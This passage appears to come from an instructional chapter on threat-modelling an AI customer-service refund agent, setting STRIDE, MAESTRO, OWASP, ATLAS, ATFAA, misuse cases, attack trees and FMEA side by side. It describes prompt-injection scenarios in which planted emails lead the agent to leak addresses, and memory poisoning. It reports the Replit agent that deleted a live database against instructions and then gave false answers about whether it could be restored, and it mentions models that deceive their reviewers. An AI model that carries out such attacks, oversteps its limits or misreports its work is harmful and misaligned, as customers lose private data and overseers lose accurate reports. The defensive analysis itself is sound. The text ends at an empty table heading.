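Frameworks made for AI often leave the same gap. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 security and governance frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. They used a three-point scale and expected an average of at least 2. Nondeterminism had the lowest average of their nine threat categories, at 1.231. The comparison is limited because the list was based on about 1,700 candidate threats generated by a language model, and the paper describes an initial review by a single certified practitioner. The list also deliberately excludes threats already documented for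 single models. But the low score is consistent with what happens when a team tries to place the Anna Berg refund.

The team is better off listing errors separately and working through them with a method designed for failures, such as failure-mode analysis. Stretching "tampering" to cover every mistake would not help much, since the word would become too broad to help the team look for anything specific.

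### MAESTRO's seven layers

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) organises the search by layers of technology instead of types of harm. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, introduced it in a post for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The layers look like this for the refund agent:

1. **Foundation models:** the language model that the shop rents. Its training may have left a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour.
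2. **Data operations:** the order database and the customer notes, which someone could poison or steal.
3. **Agent frameworks:** the software library that runs the agent's loop. A malicious update to it would affect every conversation.
4. **Deployment and infrastructure:** the servers and the software that manages them.
5. **Evaluation and observability:** the tests, logs and dashboards through which the shop judges the agent. An attacker could distort the results, or the logs could leak private data.
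6. **Security and compliance:** protective measures across all the other layers, including AI systems used for security, such as a fraud filter that screens claims.
7. **Agent ecosystem:** the setting in which the agent deals with customers, businesses and other agents. Huang places impersonation, tool misuse and manipulated goals here.

The team works in six steps. It divides the system into the layers, lists the threats in each, looks for threats that cross layers, rates the risks, plans countermeasures, and implements and monitors them. Huang names five kinds of cross-layer threat: a compromised component from a supplier, an attacker who moves from one layer to the next, privileges gained in one layer and used in another, data that leaks through a different layer, and a distorted goal that spreads from agent to agent. In his example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure and plants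 false data in the agent's data store, which corrupts the model at its next update.

A similar chain could affect the refund agent without anyone breaking in. Suppose that every month the shop adds closed cases to the agent's context as examples, choosing cases that led to no complaint. Customers who receive an undeserved refund rarely complain. The shop could therefore choose a few cases in which the agent refunded invented claims, and the agent would then approve similar claims from everyone. The problem starts in the evaluation records (layer 5), passes through the stored examples (layer 2) and ends in payments to customers (layer 7), although every step works as intended.

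The team could use STRIDE to identify this threat as tampering if its diagram showed the evaluation records and the examples. The diagram shows neither, because the team drew only the parts of the system used to answer an email. Here, the layers help the team see what its diagram is missing, which may be their most useful contribution.

The published applications give weaker support to the claim that teams need MAESTRO to find threats. In *Securing Agentic AI*, which shares its title with Narajala and Narayan's paper, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) built an agent that monitors a computer network and analysed it layer by layer. They confirmed two attacks, one that overloaded the agent with replayed network traffic and one that altered the log file it used as memory. Both attacks slowed the agent's updates or increased its computing load. These are textbook cases of denial of service and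 tampering, which STRIDE already covers, although Zambare and colleagues argue that STRIDE is inadequate for such agents.

Users of MAESTRO also disagree about which layer a threat belongs in. Huang puts tool misuse in layer 7. Leath and Huang put the choice of a tool in layer 3 and the tool's effect on outside systems in layer 4, which Huang had reserved for infrastructure. Zambare and colleagues replace the seven layers in their threat table with headings such as "Planning + Reasoning". A team can still use the layers to search for threats, but counts of threats per layer may not be comparable between teams.

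### The case against STRIDE, and the reply

The Cloud Security Alliance has published two versions of the argument that STRIDE falls short for agents. Huang accepts STRIDE as a starting point but says it needs considerable additions. He argues that it is too narrow to cover poisoned training data and other attacks on machine learning, struggles with unpredictable decisions, and does not explicitly consider how multiple agents affect one another.

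Leath and Huang argue that STRIDE works well when boundaries stay fixed, but that an agent's model decides at run time which boundaries a request will cross. Their example is a sample agent that can run commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. Their scanner found 24 assets, 169 data flows and 9 threats in the agent's code. It traced a path from a user's message through the model to all of those tools, with no permission check on the way. An injection could also persist in the agent's stored conversations. Leath and Huang argue that a list of separate weaknesses would not have revealed how serious the combination was. The article promotes their scanner, and Huang created MAESTRO, so the example comes from people with an interest in the result.

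Defenders of STRIDE can reply that its categories are meant to prompt a search for threats and need not classify them cleanly, as Microsoft said about overlapping types. Under this reading, poisoned training data is tampering, and copying a model by querying it is information disclosure. Huang's lists support this reply to some extent, because they include impersonation, tampering, repudiation and privilege escalation, as well as denial of service, which appears in four of his seven layers. For attacks, then, MAESTRO's layers mostly add places to look, which fits OWASP's description of MAESTRO as an extension of STRIDE.

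The reply is less convincing about chains. A team can follow a STRIDE finding across the diagram, but visiting elements one at a time doesn't encourage them to. The pairs of sources and tools from the previous step partly make up for this, because each pair is already a path.

STRIDE also depends on analysts knowing enough to fill in the answers. An analyst who has never heard of prompt injection is unlikely to think of it on seeing the word "tampering" beside a box marked "model". None of the STRIDE categories would prompt an analyst to ask the right question about the Anna Berg refund. STRIDE remains a reasonable way to search for attacks on an agent, provided that someone on the team knows how such attacks work and the team looks for errors separately.

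### Catalogues: OWASP, ATLAS and ATFAA

A team can get some of that knowledge from a catalogue. Procedures such as STRIDE-per-element give people steps to carry out on their own diagram, while a catalogue lists threats that others have observed or imagined. A catalogue may include attacks the team has never heard of, but it won't include details of the team's own system, such as this shop's €200 limit or the fact that claims for €201 go to one clerk. It usually makes sense to search first and then use a catalogue to find what the search missed, because people who start with a list of ten threats may not look for others.

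**OWASP's agentic threat list.** OWASP released version 1.1 of *Agentic AI* in December 2025. It covers threats that agents introduce or change, and refers readers to other guides for the rest. OWASP chose not to follow a particular method, partly because methods can put off newcomers. The document describes threats to a typical agent architecture and lets each organisation choose its own procedure. The company Fidelis Security counts 17 types of threat in the list, coded T1 to T17.

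**OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications.** OWASP (2025) published this shorter list on 9 December 2025 as its 2026 edition, and more than 100 contributors helped produce it. The table below condenses the descriptions in Sotiropoulos's slides, and its last column applies them to the shop.

| Entry | What happens | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Planted text changes the agent's task | An invoice turns "answer this complaint" into "refund this order" |
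| ASI02 Tool misuse | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | A request to "tidy up my file" leads it to overwrite correct notes |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent inherits or passes on more authority than the task needs | The refund tool holds the shop's main payment key |
| ASI04 Supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool or component brings in harmful behaviour | A parcel-tracking service returns text that recommends a refund |
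| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Not applicable, unless a tool runs scripts to open attachments |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | False content affects later sessions | A note records an exception that nobody agreed to |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents | Not applicable while the shop has one agent |
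| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault spreads through linked automated systems | A false "lost" status triggers a refund, a new shipment and a claim against the courier |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve something harmful because the agent's account is convincing | The clerk pays €900 because a summary says the policy check is complete |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | The agent closes difficult complaints without answering them |

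The entries marked "not applicable" are worth recording with their reasons. If the shop later adds a second agent that negotiates with the courier, the reason given for ASI07 will no longer hold, and the team will know which part of the threat model to revise.

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, say that the ten risks are not theoretical, and their launch post names an incident for six of them. The incident for ASI01 is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot. In a variant that Sotiropoulos describes, an attacker hides instructions in an email thread, and when the user later asks for a summary, Copilot sends earlier messages and attachments to the attacker. The post names no incident for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09, so it gives less evidence for those risks.

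The example for ASI10 shows that accidents are hard to place in this list too. Sotiropoulos defines rogue agents as compromised or malicious ones, but his example is an agent at the software company Replit that nobody had attacked. It invented a maintenance task, deleted the production database and then gave misleading answers about it. Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures, which cites OWASP's threat list, accommodates such accidents better.

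Nguyen and colleagues rank OWASP's agentic work first among the 16 frameworks they compare, with 65.3% coverage. This figure is safer to read as a relative score. It is unlikely to be the share of threats covered, because they also report that no framework covers a majority of any single category.

OWASP also keeps a Top 10 for language model applications in general. OWASP (2026) reports that the 2026 edition expands its mappings to the agentic list, MITRE ATLAS and several other frameworks. A team that has found a threat in one catalogue can use the mappings to look it up in the others.

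**MITRE ATLAS.** The American research organisation MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. ATLAS distinguishes tactics, an attacker's aims at each stage, from techniques, the ways to achieve them. An attack on the shop might begin with small claims to learn how the agent responds, continue with a planted note that lasts between sessions, and end with a series of refunds. Laying out the stages helps the shop see where it could detect the attack before any money leaves. However, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz point out that ATLAS has no steps for carrying out an assessment.

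*ATAG* (2025), a paper on attack graphs for AI agents, describes ATLAS as mainly concerned with traditional machine learning, and Narajala and Narayan make a similar criticism. Both judgements date from the first half of 2025, and MITRE has since added attack techniques that target agents, including poisoning an agent's context, so a team should check the current online version of ATLAS.

**ATFAA.** Narajala and Narayan call their own list the Advanced Threat Framework for Autonomous AI Agents, or ATFAA. It dates from April 2025 and has nine threats in five groups:

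- attacks on the agent's reasoning: redirected reasoning, and goals that someone corrupts at once or shifts gradually
- threats that persist over time: poisoned memory, including loops in which the agent later treats its own false records as evidence
- attacks on its actions: unauthorised actions, and inputs that use up computing resources
- breaches of trust: false identities, and manipulation of the people who rely on the agent
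- evasion of oversight: reviewers swamped with trivial cases, and attacks that leave no clear trail of responsibility

The belief loop is a useful addition for the refund agent. A false note leads the agent to issue one wrong refund, which it records. In the next session, the agent treats that record as proof that the note was right. Deleting the note would then not be enough, because the record of the refund would still support the false belief.

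ATFAA assigns every threat to at least one STRIDE category, so teams can add its entries to an existing STRIDE table. Memory poisoning comes under both tampering and information disclosure. It is the only threat under information disclosure, which is surprising for a list about agents that handle private data. ATFAA puts data theft through an agent's tools under unauthorised actions, so a team that sorts the list by STRIDE category could overlook it.

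Narajala and Narayan had seven security researchers and AI practitioners review the framework, and say that it rests mainly on theory, published work and expert opinion, without extensive attacks on live systems. The framework's likelihood ratings are therefore informed guesses. ATFAA and OWASP both number their threats from T1, so an entry in the shop's threat model needs a prefix to be clear, as in "ATFAA T3" or "OWASP T3".

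## Misuse cases: deliberate abuse and mistaken use

STRIDE and the catalogues give the team a list of short entries, such as "a reply includes another customer's address". A misuse case expands such an entry into a short scenario that adds who would cause the problem, how, and what the shop should require of the system. It is based on the use case, in which software teams describe one complete interaction with a system, such as withdrawing cash from an ATM.

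### From use cases to misuse cases

*Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis* (McDermott and Fox, 1999) proposed the "abuse case", a complete interaction that ends in harm to the system, its users or others with a stake in it. The harm must be actual, so an intruder completes an abuse case by posting a secret key on a public website, but not by merely seeing the key. McDermott and Fox wanted a description that customers and ordinary developers could read, because few of them understood security specialists' mathematical models.

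An abuse case describes the attacker's resources, skills and long-term objectives. For an online lab that teaches computer security, McDermott and Fox invented a "Script Kiddie", who spends about 24 hours attacking with other people's tools, and a "Nazgul", a skilled professional with an organisation's budget and up to 90 days. These descriptions help a team judge whether a defence is good enough. For example, a short encryption key might stop the Script Kiddie but not the Nazgul.

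Sindre and Opdahl use the now more common term "misuse case" in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*. Their main point is that customers' security concerns are usually about what should *not* happen. The team can record that as a requirement and let the designers decide how to prevent it. If the team records only the countermeasure, the reason for it gets lost, and nobody knows what to revisit when the threat grows.

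Their full template is long. A condensed version needs six fields:

- **Actor:** who does it, with what resources and skills
- **Goal:** what the actor wants
- **Preconditions:** what must be true for the scenario to work
- **Steps:** what the actor and the system do, in order
- **Harm:** who loses what
- **Requirement:** what must not happen

The preconditions are especially useful to designers, because making any one of them false stops the scenario.

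### Two cases for the refund agent

**A customer argues the agent into a refund that is not due**

- **Actor:** a customer with a real order, no technical skill and a free evening
- **Goal:** to keep a €140 jacket and get the money back
- **Preconditions:** the model decides whether a claim is valid; it can pay up to €200 without a clerk; a refused customer can simply write again
- **Steps:** (1) The customer reports that the parcel never arrived. (2) The agent finds the courier's record of a signature and refuses. (3) The customer writes again, now blaming a neighbour, then again, citing an exception that the shop supposedly made last year. (4) One version persuades the model, and the refund tool pays. (5) The customer does the same with the next order.
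- **Harm:** the shop loses the jacket and €140 each time
- **Requirement:** the shop must not refund an order as lost without a clerk's decision when the courier holds a signature for it

This customer uses only the agent's normal functions, which is why Sindre and Opdahl advise teams to write the ordinary use cases first. Retrying also matters more than it would with ordinary software. If one email in twenty succeeded, and the attempts were independent, at least one of ten emails would succeed about 40% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{10}$).

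**An outsider plants instructions in an email**

- **Actor:** someone looking for a customer who has moved away; he knows her email address and can hide text in a document
- **Goal:** to learn her new address
- **Preconditions:** the agent reads documents that customers forward; it can look up the sender's orders; its replies can contain images from outside servers
- **Steps:** (1) The outsider sends the customer a false delivery notice with hidden instructions. (2) She forwards it to the shop and asks whether it is genuine. (3) The agent looks up her order, which contains the new address. (4) The model follows the hidden text and adds an image to its reply, with her address inside the image's web address. (5) When she opens the reply, her mail program requests the image, and the outsider's server records the request.
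- **Harm:** the outsider knows where she lives
- **Requirement:** one customer's details must not reach anyone else

### Refining the second case into an attack tree

The steps above describe only one route. An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and branches into the things that must happen and the different ways each can happen. McDermott and Fox used a similar tree to show which parts of a system an attacker might exploit for the same abuse. For the outsider, all three of these steps must succeed:

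- **The planted text reaches the model**, because either
  - the outsider writes to the shop himself, or
  - the customer forwards his document.
- **The model reads the customer's order.**
- **The address leaves the shop**, because the agent
  - replies to the sender,
  - writes to another address that the planted text names, or
  - includes an image from the outsider's server.

Two ways in and three ways out make six combinations. Five of them give the outsider the customer's address, and the sixth only shows the customer her own address.

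Changing the lookup tool to return only the sender's own orders would block the three routes that start with the outsider's email, provided he can't forge the customer's address. The two that start with the document she forwards would remain, because she is the sender. To block those, the shop would also have to remove outside images and restrict who receives the agent's emails. A team that worked only from the written scenario might have removed only the images.

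### From attack trees to ATAG's attack graphs

Drawing trees by hand becomes laborious when several agents pass work to each other and many routes share the same steps. In *ATAG*, Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues automate part of this with MulVAL, an open-source program that computes attack graphs for computer networks. The analyst supplies two kinds of input:

- **Facts** describe the application: which agent receives the user's input, which agents exchange data, which language model each one runs on, which weaknesses that model has, and which safeguards are missing.
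- **Rules** state what follows from the facts. One rule makes an agent vulnerable to prompt injection if it receives user input, runs on a model with a particular known weakness and lacks input sanitisation (a filter that cleans incoming text).

The conclusion of one rule can be a condition of the next. If the first agent is vulnerable and passes its output to a second agent with internet access, another rule may mark the second agent as vulnerable too. MulVAL applies the rules and draws the resulting chains of facts, attack steps and goals. The known weaknesses come from a database of 44 records, which Gandhi and colleagues built from three papers and their own attacks.

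The method was tried on two applications. The first was a trip planner with three agents that ran in sequence. An instruction in the travel request sent the second agent to a malicious website, and the third then put a dangerous location in the itinerary. The second application answered emails through an orchestrating agent and four specialists. The attacker's first email got a reply that revealed one agent's internal instructions. The attacker then used that knowledge in a second email to obtain the subjects, senders and opening words of confidential messages. The generated graphs contained both attack chains.

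This result shows that the method can represent known attacks, but gives little evidence that it finds new ones. This is because Gandhi and colleagues wrote the rules for each scenario themselves, and some rules specify the exact weakness the attack exploited. The rules also treat a safeguard as either present or missing. Once an analyst records that an agent has input sanitisation, the prompt-injection rule no longer applies to it, even though real filters let some attacks through.

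The published rules mostly describe chains between agents, so they would be of little use to the shop while it has only one. If it added several agents, it could rerun the analysis after each change to see which paths had appeared or disappeared.

### Using the application against other people

The customer with the jacket uses the agent to harm its owner. People can also use an application to harm someone else, and the owner may lose nothing at first. Microsoft suggests asking who the adversary is, what they want, and how the system could help them, "intentionally or not". The last question is the most likely to uncover cases where someone other than the owner is harmed.

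McDermott and Fox's teaching lab is an early example. Its exercises explain how to break into computers, so an intruder who copies them becomes more capable of attacking others. McDermott and Fox list this as a separate harm, for which the lab's users would share responsibility. A fraudster might try to make the refund agent email customers a link to a fake payment page. The email would really come from the shop, so the usual advice to check the sender's address would not protect them.

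A fix can create this kind of misuse. *An Anti-Pattern for Misuse Cases* (Dashti and Radomirović, 2018) describes a political party's website that rejects a second registration with the same email address. Anyone can type in a public figure's address and learn from the error message whether that person has an account. The party could send every response by email, so only the owner of the address sees it. But then anyone could use the form to flood a stranger's inbox, and the site would need to limit messages per address. The shop would face the same problem if it emailed the customer on record to confirm every refund request.

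### Mistaken use

The six fields also work when nobody intends harm. Sindre and Opdahl note that some misuse happens by accident, and Scenario Plus' *Misuse Cases* extends the method beyond security and human attackers. Microsoft distinguishes three patterns of mistaken use: people overestimate the system, use it outside its purpose, or accept wrong output. The table applies them to the shop.

| Field | Overestimating the system | Using it outside its purpose | Accepting wrong output |
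|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | A customer with a sparking heater | A manager who reviews accounts | The clerk |
| Goal | To find out whether the heater is safe | To identify dishonest customers | To settle a €900 claim for two chairs |
| Preconditions | The agent answers technical questions | The manager can read the agent's notes | The clerk sees only the agent's summary |
| Steps | The agent calls the sparks normal, and the customer takes this as expert advice | The manager treats "many claims" in a note as proof of fraud and closes the account | The summary omits that the customer is keeping one chair, and the clerk approves the full amount |
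| Harm | A fire | An honest customer loses an account | The shop overpays by €450 |
| Requirement | The agent must not judge whether a product reported as dangerous is safe | Nobody may close an account on the strength of the notes alone | The clerk must not approve a claim without seeing the original email and the order |

The shop can counter the dishonest customer by refusing what he wants. But the people in this table have legitimate goals, so the shop has to help them notice the problem or send them to a better source. Microsoft attributes overreliance mainly to designs that make errors hard to spot.

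A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" is easy to add but probably won't do much. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research relevant to AI advisers that organisations offer to customers, patients and staff, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Citing sources helped more because it made answers easier to check, whereas explanations alone could make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. A warning may not protect the owner from liability either. The paper cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information even though the correct information was elsewhere on the same website.

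### How often people accept wrong answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. In the first of four experiments, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, facts and logic, each with two possible answers. Each student then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. The students found out the correct answer after each conversation.

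In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the student's original answer, and it was correct about half the time. Jones and colleagues counted how many students switched to the model's answer. This is a common measure of reliance, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the "switch fraction".

| The model's record in the first four conversations | Students who switched in the fifth |
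|---|---|
| Always right | 95% |
| Right half the time | 80% |
| Always wrong | 61% |

Chance alone would have produced about 40%, so the students still followed a model that had just been wrong four times in a row. When a previously reliable model argued for a false answer, 96% accepted it. Overall accuracy on the final question fell from 51% before the conversation to 47% afterwards.

Without feedback, the model's record no longer helped people decide whether to trust it. They accepted a consistently wrong model's answers 48% of the time and a consistently right model's answers 38% of the time.

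These figures are probably higher than ordinary use would produce. Jones and colleagues instructed the model to persuade and allowed it to give false information, and the student in this experiment felt unsure about the last question. The finding about feedback is more relevant to the shop, because a clerk who approves a refund may never learn whether it was due. The shop could recheck a sample of approved claims and tell the clerks the results.

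Research on people who supervise agents supports this. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) studied 36 participants overseeing a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily spotted faulty work when a check visibly failed, but when the checks passed despite a defect, they often missed it and remained highly confident. The clerk's incomplete summary is like a defect that passes the checks, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

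Anthropic's study of paid developers already suggested that people approve dangerous actions too readily. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis in which participants approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions that prompts showed them, depending on the set-up. The content of the prompts may be part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links user review to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. Of those 105, 80 involved users who had approved actions automatically, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. A prompt for the clerk should therefore show the effect, such as "pay €900 for two chairs, one returned".

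### Whether the list of misuse cases ever ends

Customers can write anything to the refund agent, so the list of possible misuse cases can seem endless. Dashti and Radomirović describe this problem in ordinary software, where analysts who try to imagine every possible attack get stuck and often fall back on well-known attacks that have little to do with their system. A case that just says "prompt injection" would be an example, because it applies to almost any agent and includes nothing specific to refunds. Dashti and Radomirović recommend starting from the system's functions and asking how someone could misuse each one.

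A practical way to find an agent's misuse cases is to start from the harmful actions. The shop's never-do list has five lines, and the team can pair each with five kinds of actor: a dishonest customer, an outsider, a member of staff, a supplier and a well-meaning user. That gives at most 25 combinations, some of which make little sense. All the ways the customer might ask for €140 belong to one case, because the harm and the requirement are the same. McDermott and Fox likewise treat an abuse case as a family of interactions, and would merge two password thefts that differ only in a technical detail. They also advise caution before discarding a case as unlikely.

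The limit covers only the harms on the list. It works best for payments, where the tool can do only a few things. Outgoing email is harder, because a sentence can do harm in ways that nobody listed. A never-do list also omits things the agent *should* do, such as paying a valid claim. *Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models* (van Lamsweerde, 2004) describes a method that starts instead from the system's goals and looks for ways an attacker could obstruct them. If the team applied this method to the goal "customers with valid claims get their money", they would again find the flooded inbox from the STRIDE table.

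## Failure-mode analysis of agents

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines each part of a system for ways it could fail, with or without an attacker. It can therefore cover accidents such as a refund sent to the wrong customer named Anna Berg, which misuse cases don't naturally cover because they require a person with a goal. Engineers in aerospace, car making and medical devices relied on FMEA long before anyone tried it on language models.

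### The six steps and the risk priority number

*An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) sets out a generic procedure:

1. The team lists what the system has to do and breaks this down into functions.
2. For each component or function, it lists the failure modes, meaning the ways in which the part could fail to do its job. A bearing, for example, may crack or break.
3. It looks for the causes of each failure mode.
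4. It follows the effects, first locally and then through the wider system.
5. It scores each failure mode for severity, occurrence and detection.
6. It proposes actions to reduce the risk or compensate for it.

Failure-mode analysis works forward from a component's failure to its effects, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out. An attack tree starts from the harm instead, so it covers only harms that someone has already thought of.

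The three scores each run from 1 to 10, and their product is the risk priority number:

$$\text{RPN} = \text{severity} \times \text{occurrence} \times \text{detection}$$

The result lies between 1 and 1,000. The detection score is easy to misread, because a 10 means that the failure will probably go unnoticed.

Here are two rows for the refund agent, transposed to fit the page. The first describes an accident and the second an attack.

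| Column | Wrong order matched | Poisoned customer note |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Find the order that a complaint is about | Keep notes that help with later complaints |
| Failure mode | The agent picks another customer's order | A note records an exception that nobody agreed to |
| Cause | Two customers share a name, and the email gives no order number | An email leads the agent to save "need not return goods" |
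| Local effect | The refund tool pays against the wrong order | Prompt assembly adds the note whenever this customer writes |
| Effect on the shop | One customer gets money she never asked for, and the other is still waiting | The shop pays again and again for goods it never gets back |
| Current detection | The customer who is still waiting complains | None, since nobody reads the notes |
| Severity | 5 | 7 |
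| Occurrence | 6 | 3 |
| Detection | 4 | 9 |
| RPN | 120 | 189 |
| Action | Code checks that the order belongs to the sender before it pays | Code ignores notes when it checks whether a refund is due |

The scores are guesses by an invented team, and small changes to them can alter the ranking. If the team lowered the note's occurrence and detection scores by one point each, its RPN would fall to 112 and the accident would come first. Published ratings are no more reliable. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the severity ratings in its table of agent failures as illustrative judgements without empirical validation. Those ratings also account for how easily someone could detect the failure before it does harm, so a team that multiplied them by a detection score would count detection twice.

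### Equal numbers for unequal risks

Multiplying the scores can hide severity, which matters most. A failure with severity 10, occurrence 2 and detection 5 has an RPN of 100, and so does one with severity 5, occurrence 4 and detection 5. In the shop, the first might be a reply that tells a customer to keep using the sparking heater, and the second a refund on the wrong order. A team that works down a list sorted by RPN would treat the two as equally urgent, even though the first could cause a house fire.

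The scores are also ranks, and the distance between neighbouring ranks varies. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) uses a radiotherapy scale that ties the scores to percentages. Going from 1 to 2 on either occurrence or detection doubles the RPN. On occurrence, that step doubles the frequency of a failure, from 0.01% to 0.02%. On detection, it raises the chance that a failure goes unnoticed twentyfold, from 0.01% to 0.2%.

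In 2019, the joint FMEA handbook from the American car industry group AIAG and its German counterpart VDA replaced the risk priority number with an "action priority" of high, medium or low. The team looks up its three scores in a table that gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. The heater reply in the example above would get a medium priority and the wrong refund a low one. For a high priority, the team must find an action or explain in writing why the existing controls are enough. The table removes the false equality, but the scores can still be wrong.

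### What is harder with a language model

**Failures depend on the input.** A bearing cracks in a few known ways, and its maker can estimate how often. The refund agent, however, may match orders almost perfectly when an email contains an order number and poorly when it contains only "my parcel, Anna Berg". A single occurrence score for "wrong order matched" would average the two cases and be inaccurate for both. Splitting the row by the condition that triggers the failure helps, although customers will keep producing conditions that nobody listed. A row labelled only "the model hallucinates" is useless because it doesn't point to any particular check.

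A wrong answer can also come from outside the model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a version of FMEA for AI that includes causes such as changed data, tool timeouts, altered interfaces and unclear rules on who handles a problem. If the courier renames the status "signed for", the agent may start treating delivered parcels as lost even though neither the model nor its instructions have changed.

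**Fluent errors are hard to detect.** A reply about the wrong order can be as polite and well organised as a reply about the right one. Detection scores, which rise as failures become harder to detect, are therefore high for many of the model's failures. They are also the least certain scores, because the team can't count failures that nobody noticed. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* gives the extreme example of a model that learns in training to deceive its reviewers. It rates the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low but above zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low, since deception is by definition not obvious. The resulting rank isn't based on measurements, though it may justify further study.

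*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) avoids part of the problem by multiplying severity and probability by exposure instead of detection. This suits its purpose of sorting failures that monitoring has already flagged, but a team still designing its system can't leave detection out.

**One error can affect later steps.** *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes how a hallucination can lead to a wrong tool call and then influence later steps. Suppose the refund agent misreads one digit of an order number. The later steps all work as designed: the lookup tool returns the order with that number, the refund tool pays the amount shown, and the agent saves an accurate note of the payment. FMEA examines one failure at a time, so the table will include this chain only if someone traces the effects of the misreading through to the note.

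Asking the agent to check its own work may not help. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that retrieve documents as they work, warns that self-review can suffer from the same errors it is supposed to catch. In the example, if the agent reread its context, it would find an order, an amount and a payment that all agree.

### The Replit deletion

The Replit accident that OWASP uses as its example of a rogue agent shows how hard some columns of a failure-mode table are to fill in. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his public account, he had declared a freeze on all changes and repeatedly told the agent to do nothing without permission. The agent still wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then told him he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

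The failure mode is that the agent runs a destructive command on live data. The effect was smaller than it first appeared. Detection was poor because Lemkin had to rely on the agent's own messages, and one of the most important was false.

The cause is harder to identify. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had panicked after a query returned nothing. An FMEA team shouldn't copy that explanation into the table, because a model generates explanations the same way it generates any other text, and they may have little to do with what led to the command. It is safer to record as causes that the agent could delete live data and that the freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation. Replit's chief executive announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, which limits the damage regardless of why the model issued the command.

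### Microsoft's taxonomies of 2019 and 2025

A team with no experience of how agents fail can start from a published list of failure modes. Microsoft has issued three, and the differences between them reflect changes in the technology.

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), from Microsoft and Harvard University, was the first list of failure modes. It has 11 intentional failures, which an attacker causes, and 6 unintended ones, in which a system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The systems were mostly classifiers and predictors. In one attack, researchers added false records to the training data of a program that set doses of the blood thinner warfarin. These made up 8% of the data and changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients. The unintended failures include testing a system under unrealistic conditions and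 using it in an environment that differs from the test environment.

For each attack, Siva Kumar and colleagues also recorded whether the attacker breaks into anything in the traditional sense. In 7 of the 11, the attacker doesn't, and only sends input that any user could send. The planted invoice works the same way. As a result of the list, Microsoft gave all its engineers who build machine-learning systems a threat model to work through before release.

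Agents needed a new list of failure modes, and Microsoft published one in April 2025 in the white paper *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*. Bryan, Severi and colleagues describe their work as a failure mode and effects analysis of current and expected agents. They drew on interviews with outside developers, internal reviews and tests by Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. Each entry has a description, likely effects and a sample scenario, but no occurrence or detection scores, which would depend on the particular system.

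Microsoft classifies each of the 27 entries as a security or safety failure, and as novel or existing. Security failures damage the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, while safety failures harm users or society. Novel failures occur only in agents, while existing ones also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents.

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 4 entries, such as an agent that puts its objective above people's safety | 6 entries, such as a malicious agent that poses as a legitimate one |
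| Existing | 7 entries, such as hallucinations and misinterpreted instructions | 10 entries, such as memory poisoning and bypass of human approval |

The "novel" label is a poor guide to what a team should examine first. All six novel security failures concern systems with several agents, and the shop has only one. Most of what could go wrong with the refund agent is in the "existing" row, including the Anna Berg refund, which would count as a hallucination or a misinterpretation depending on its cause.

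In the sample scenario for one novel safety entry, an agent has to keep adding records to a database that is running out of space, so it deletes all the old records to make room. The Replit deletion three months later resembled this scenario, and also involved an agent with legitimate access and no attacker.

### Version 2.0 and its seven additions

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* announced version 2.0 of the company's agent taxonomy in June 2026. The first version was largely a forecast, while the second draws on a year of red-team work against agents in use. Between the two versions, companies began to use agents that operate software through its on-screen interface, and OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, spread within weeks of its launch in January 2026. A security audit soon found 512 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, and 336 add-ons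 in its marketplace were malicious.

| Addition | What happens | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
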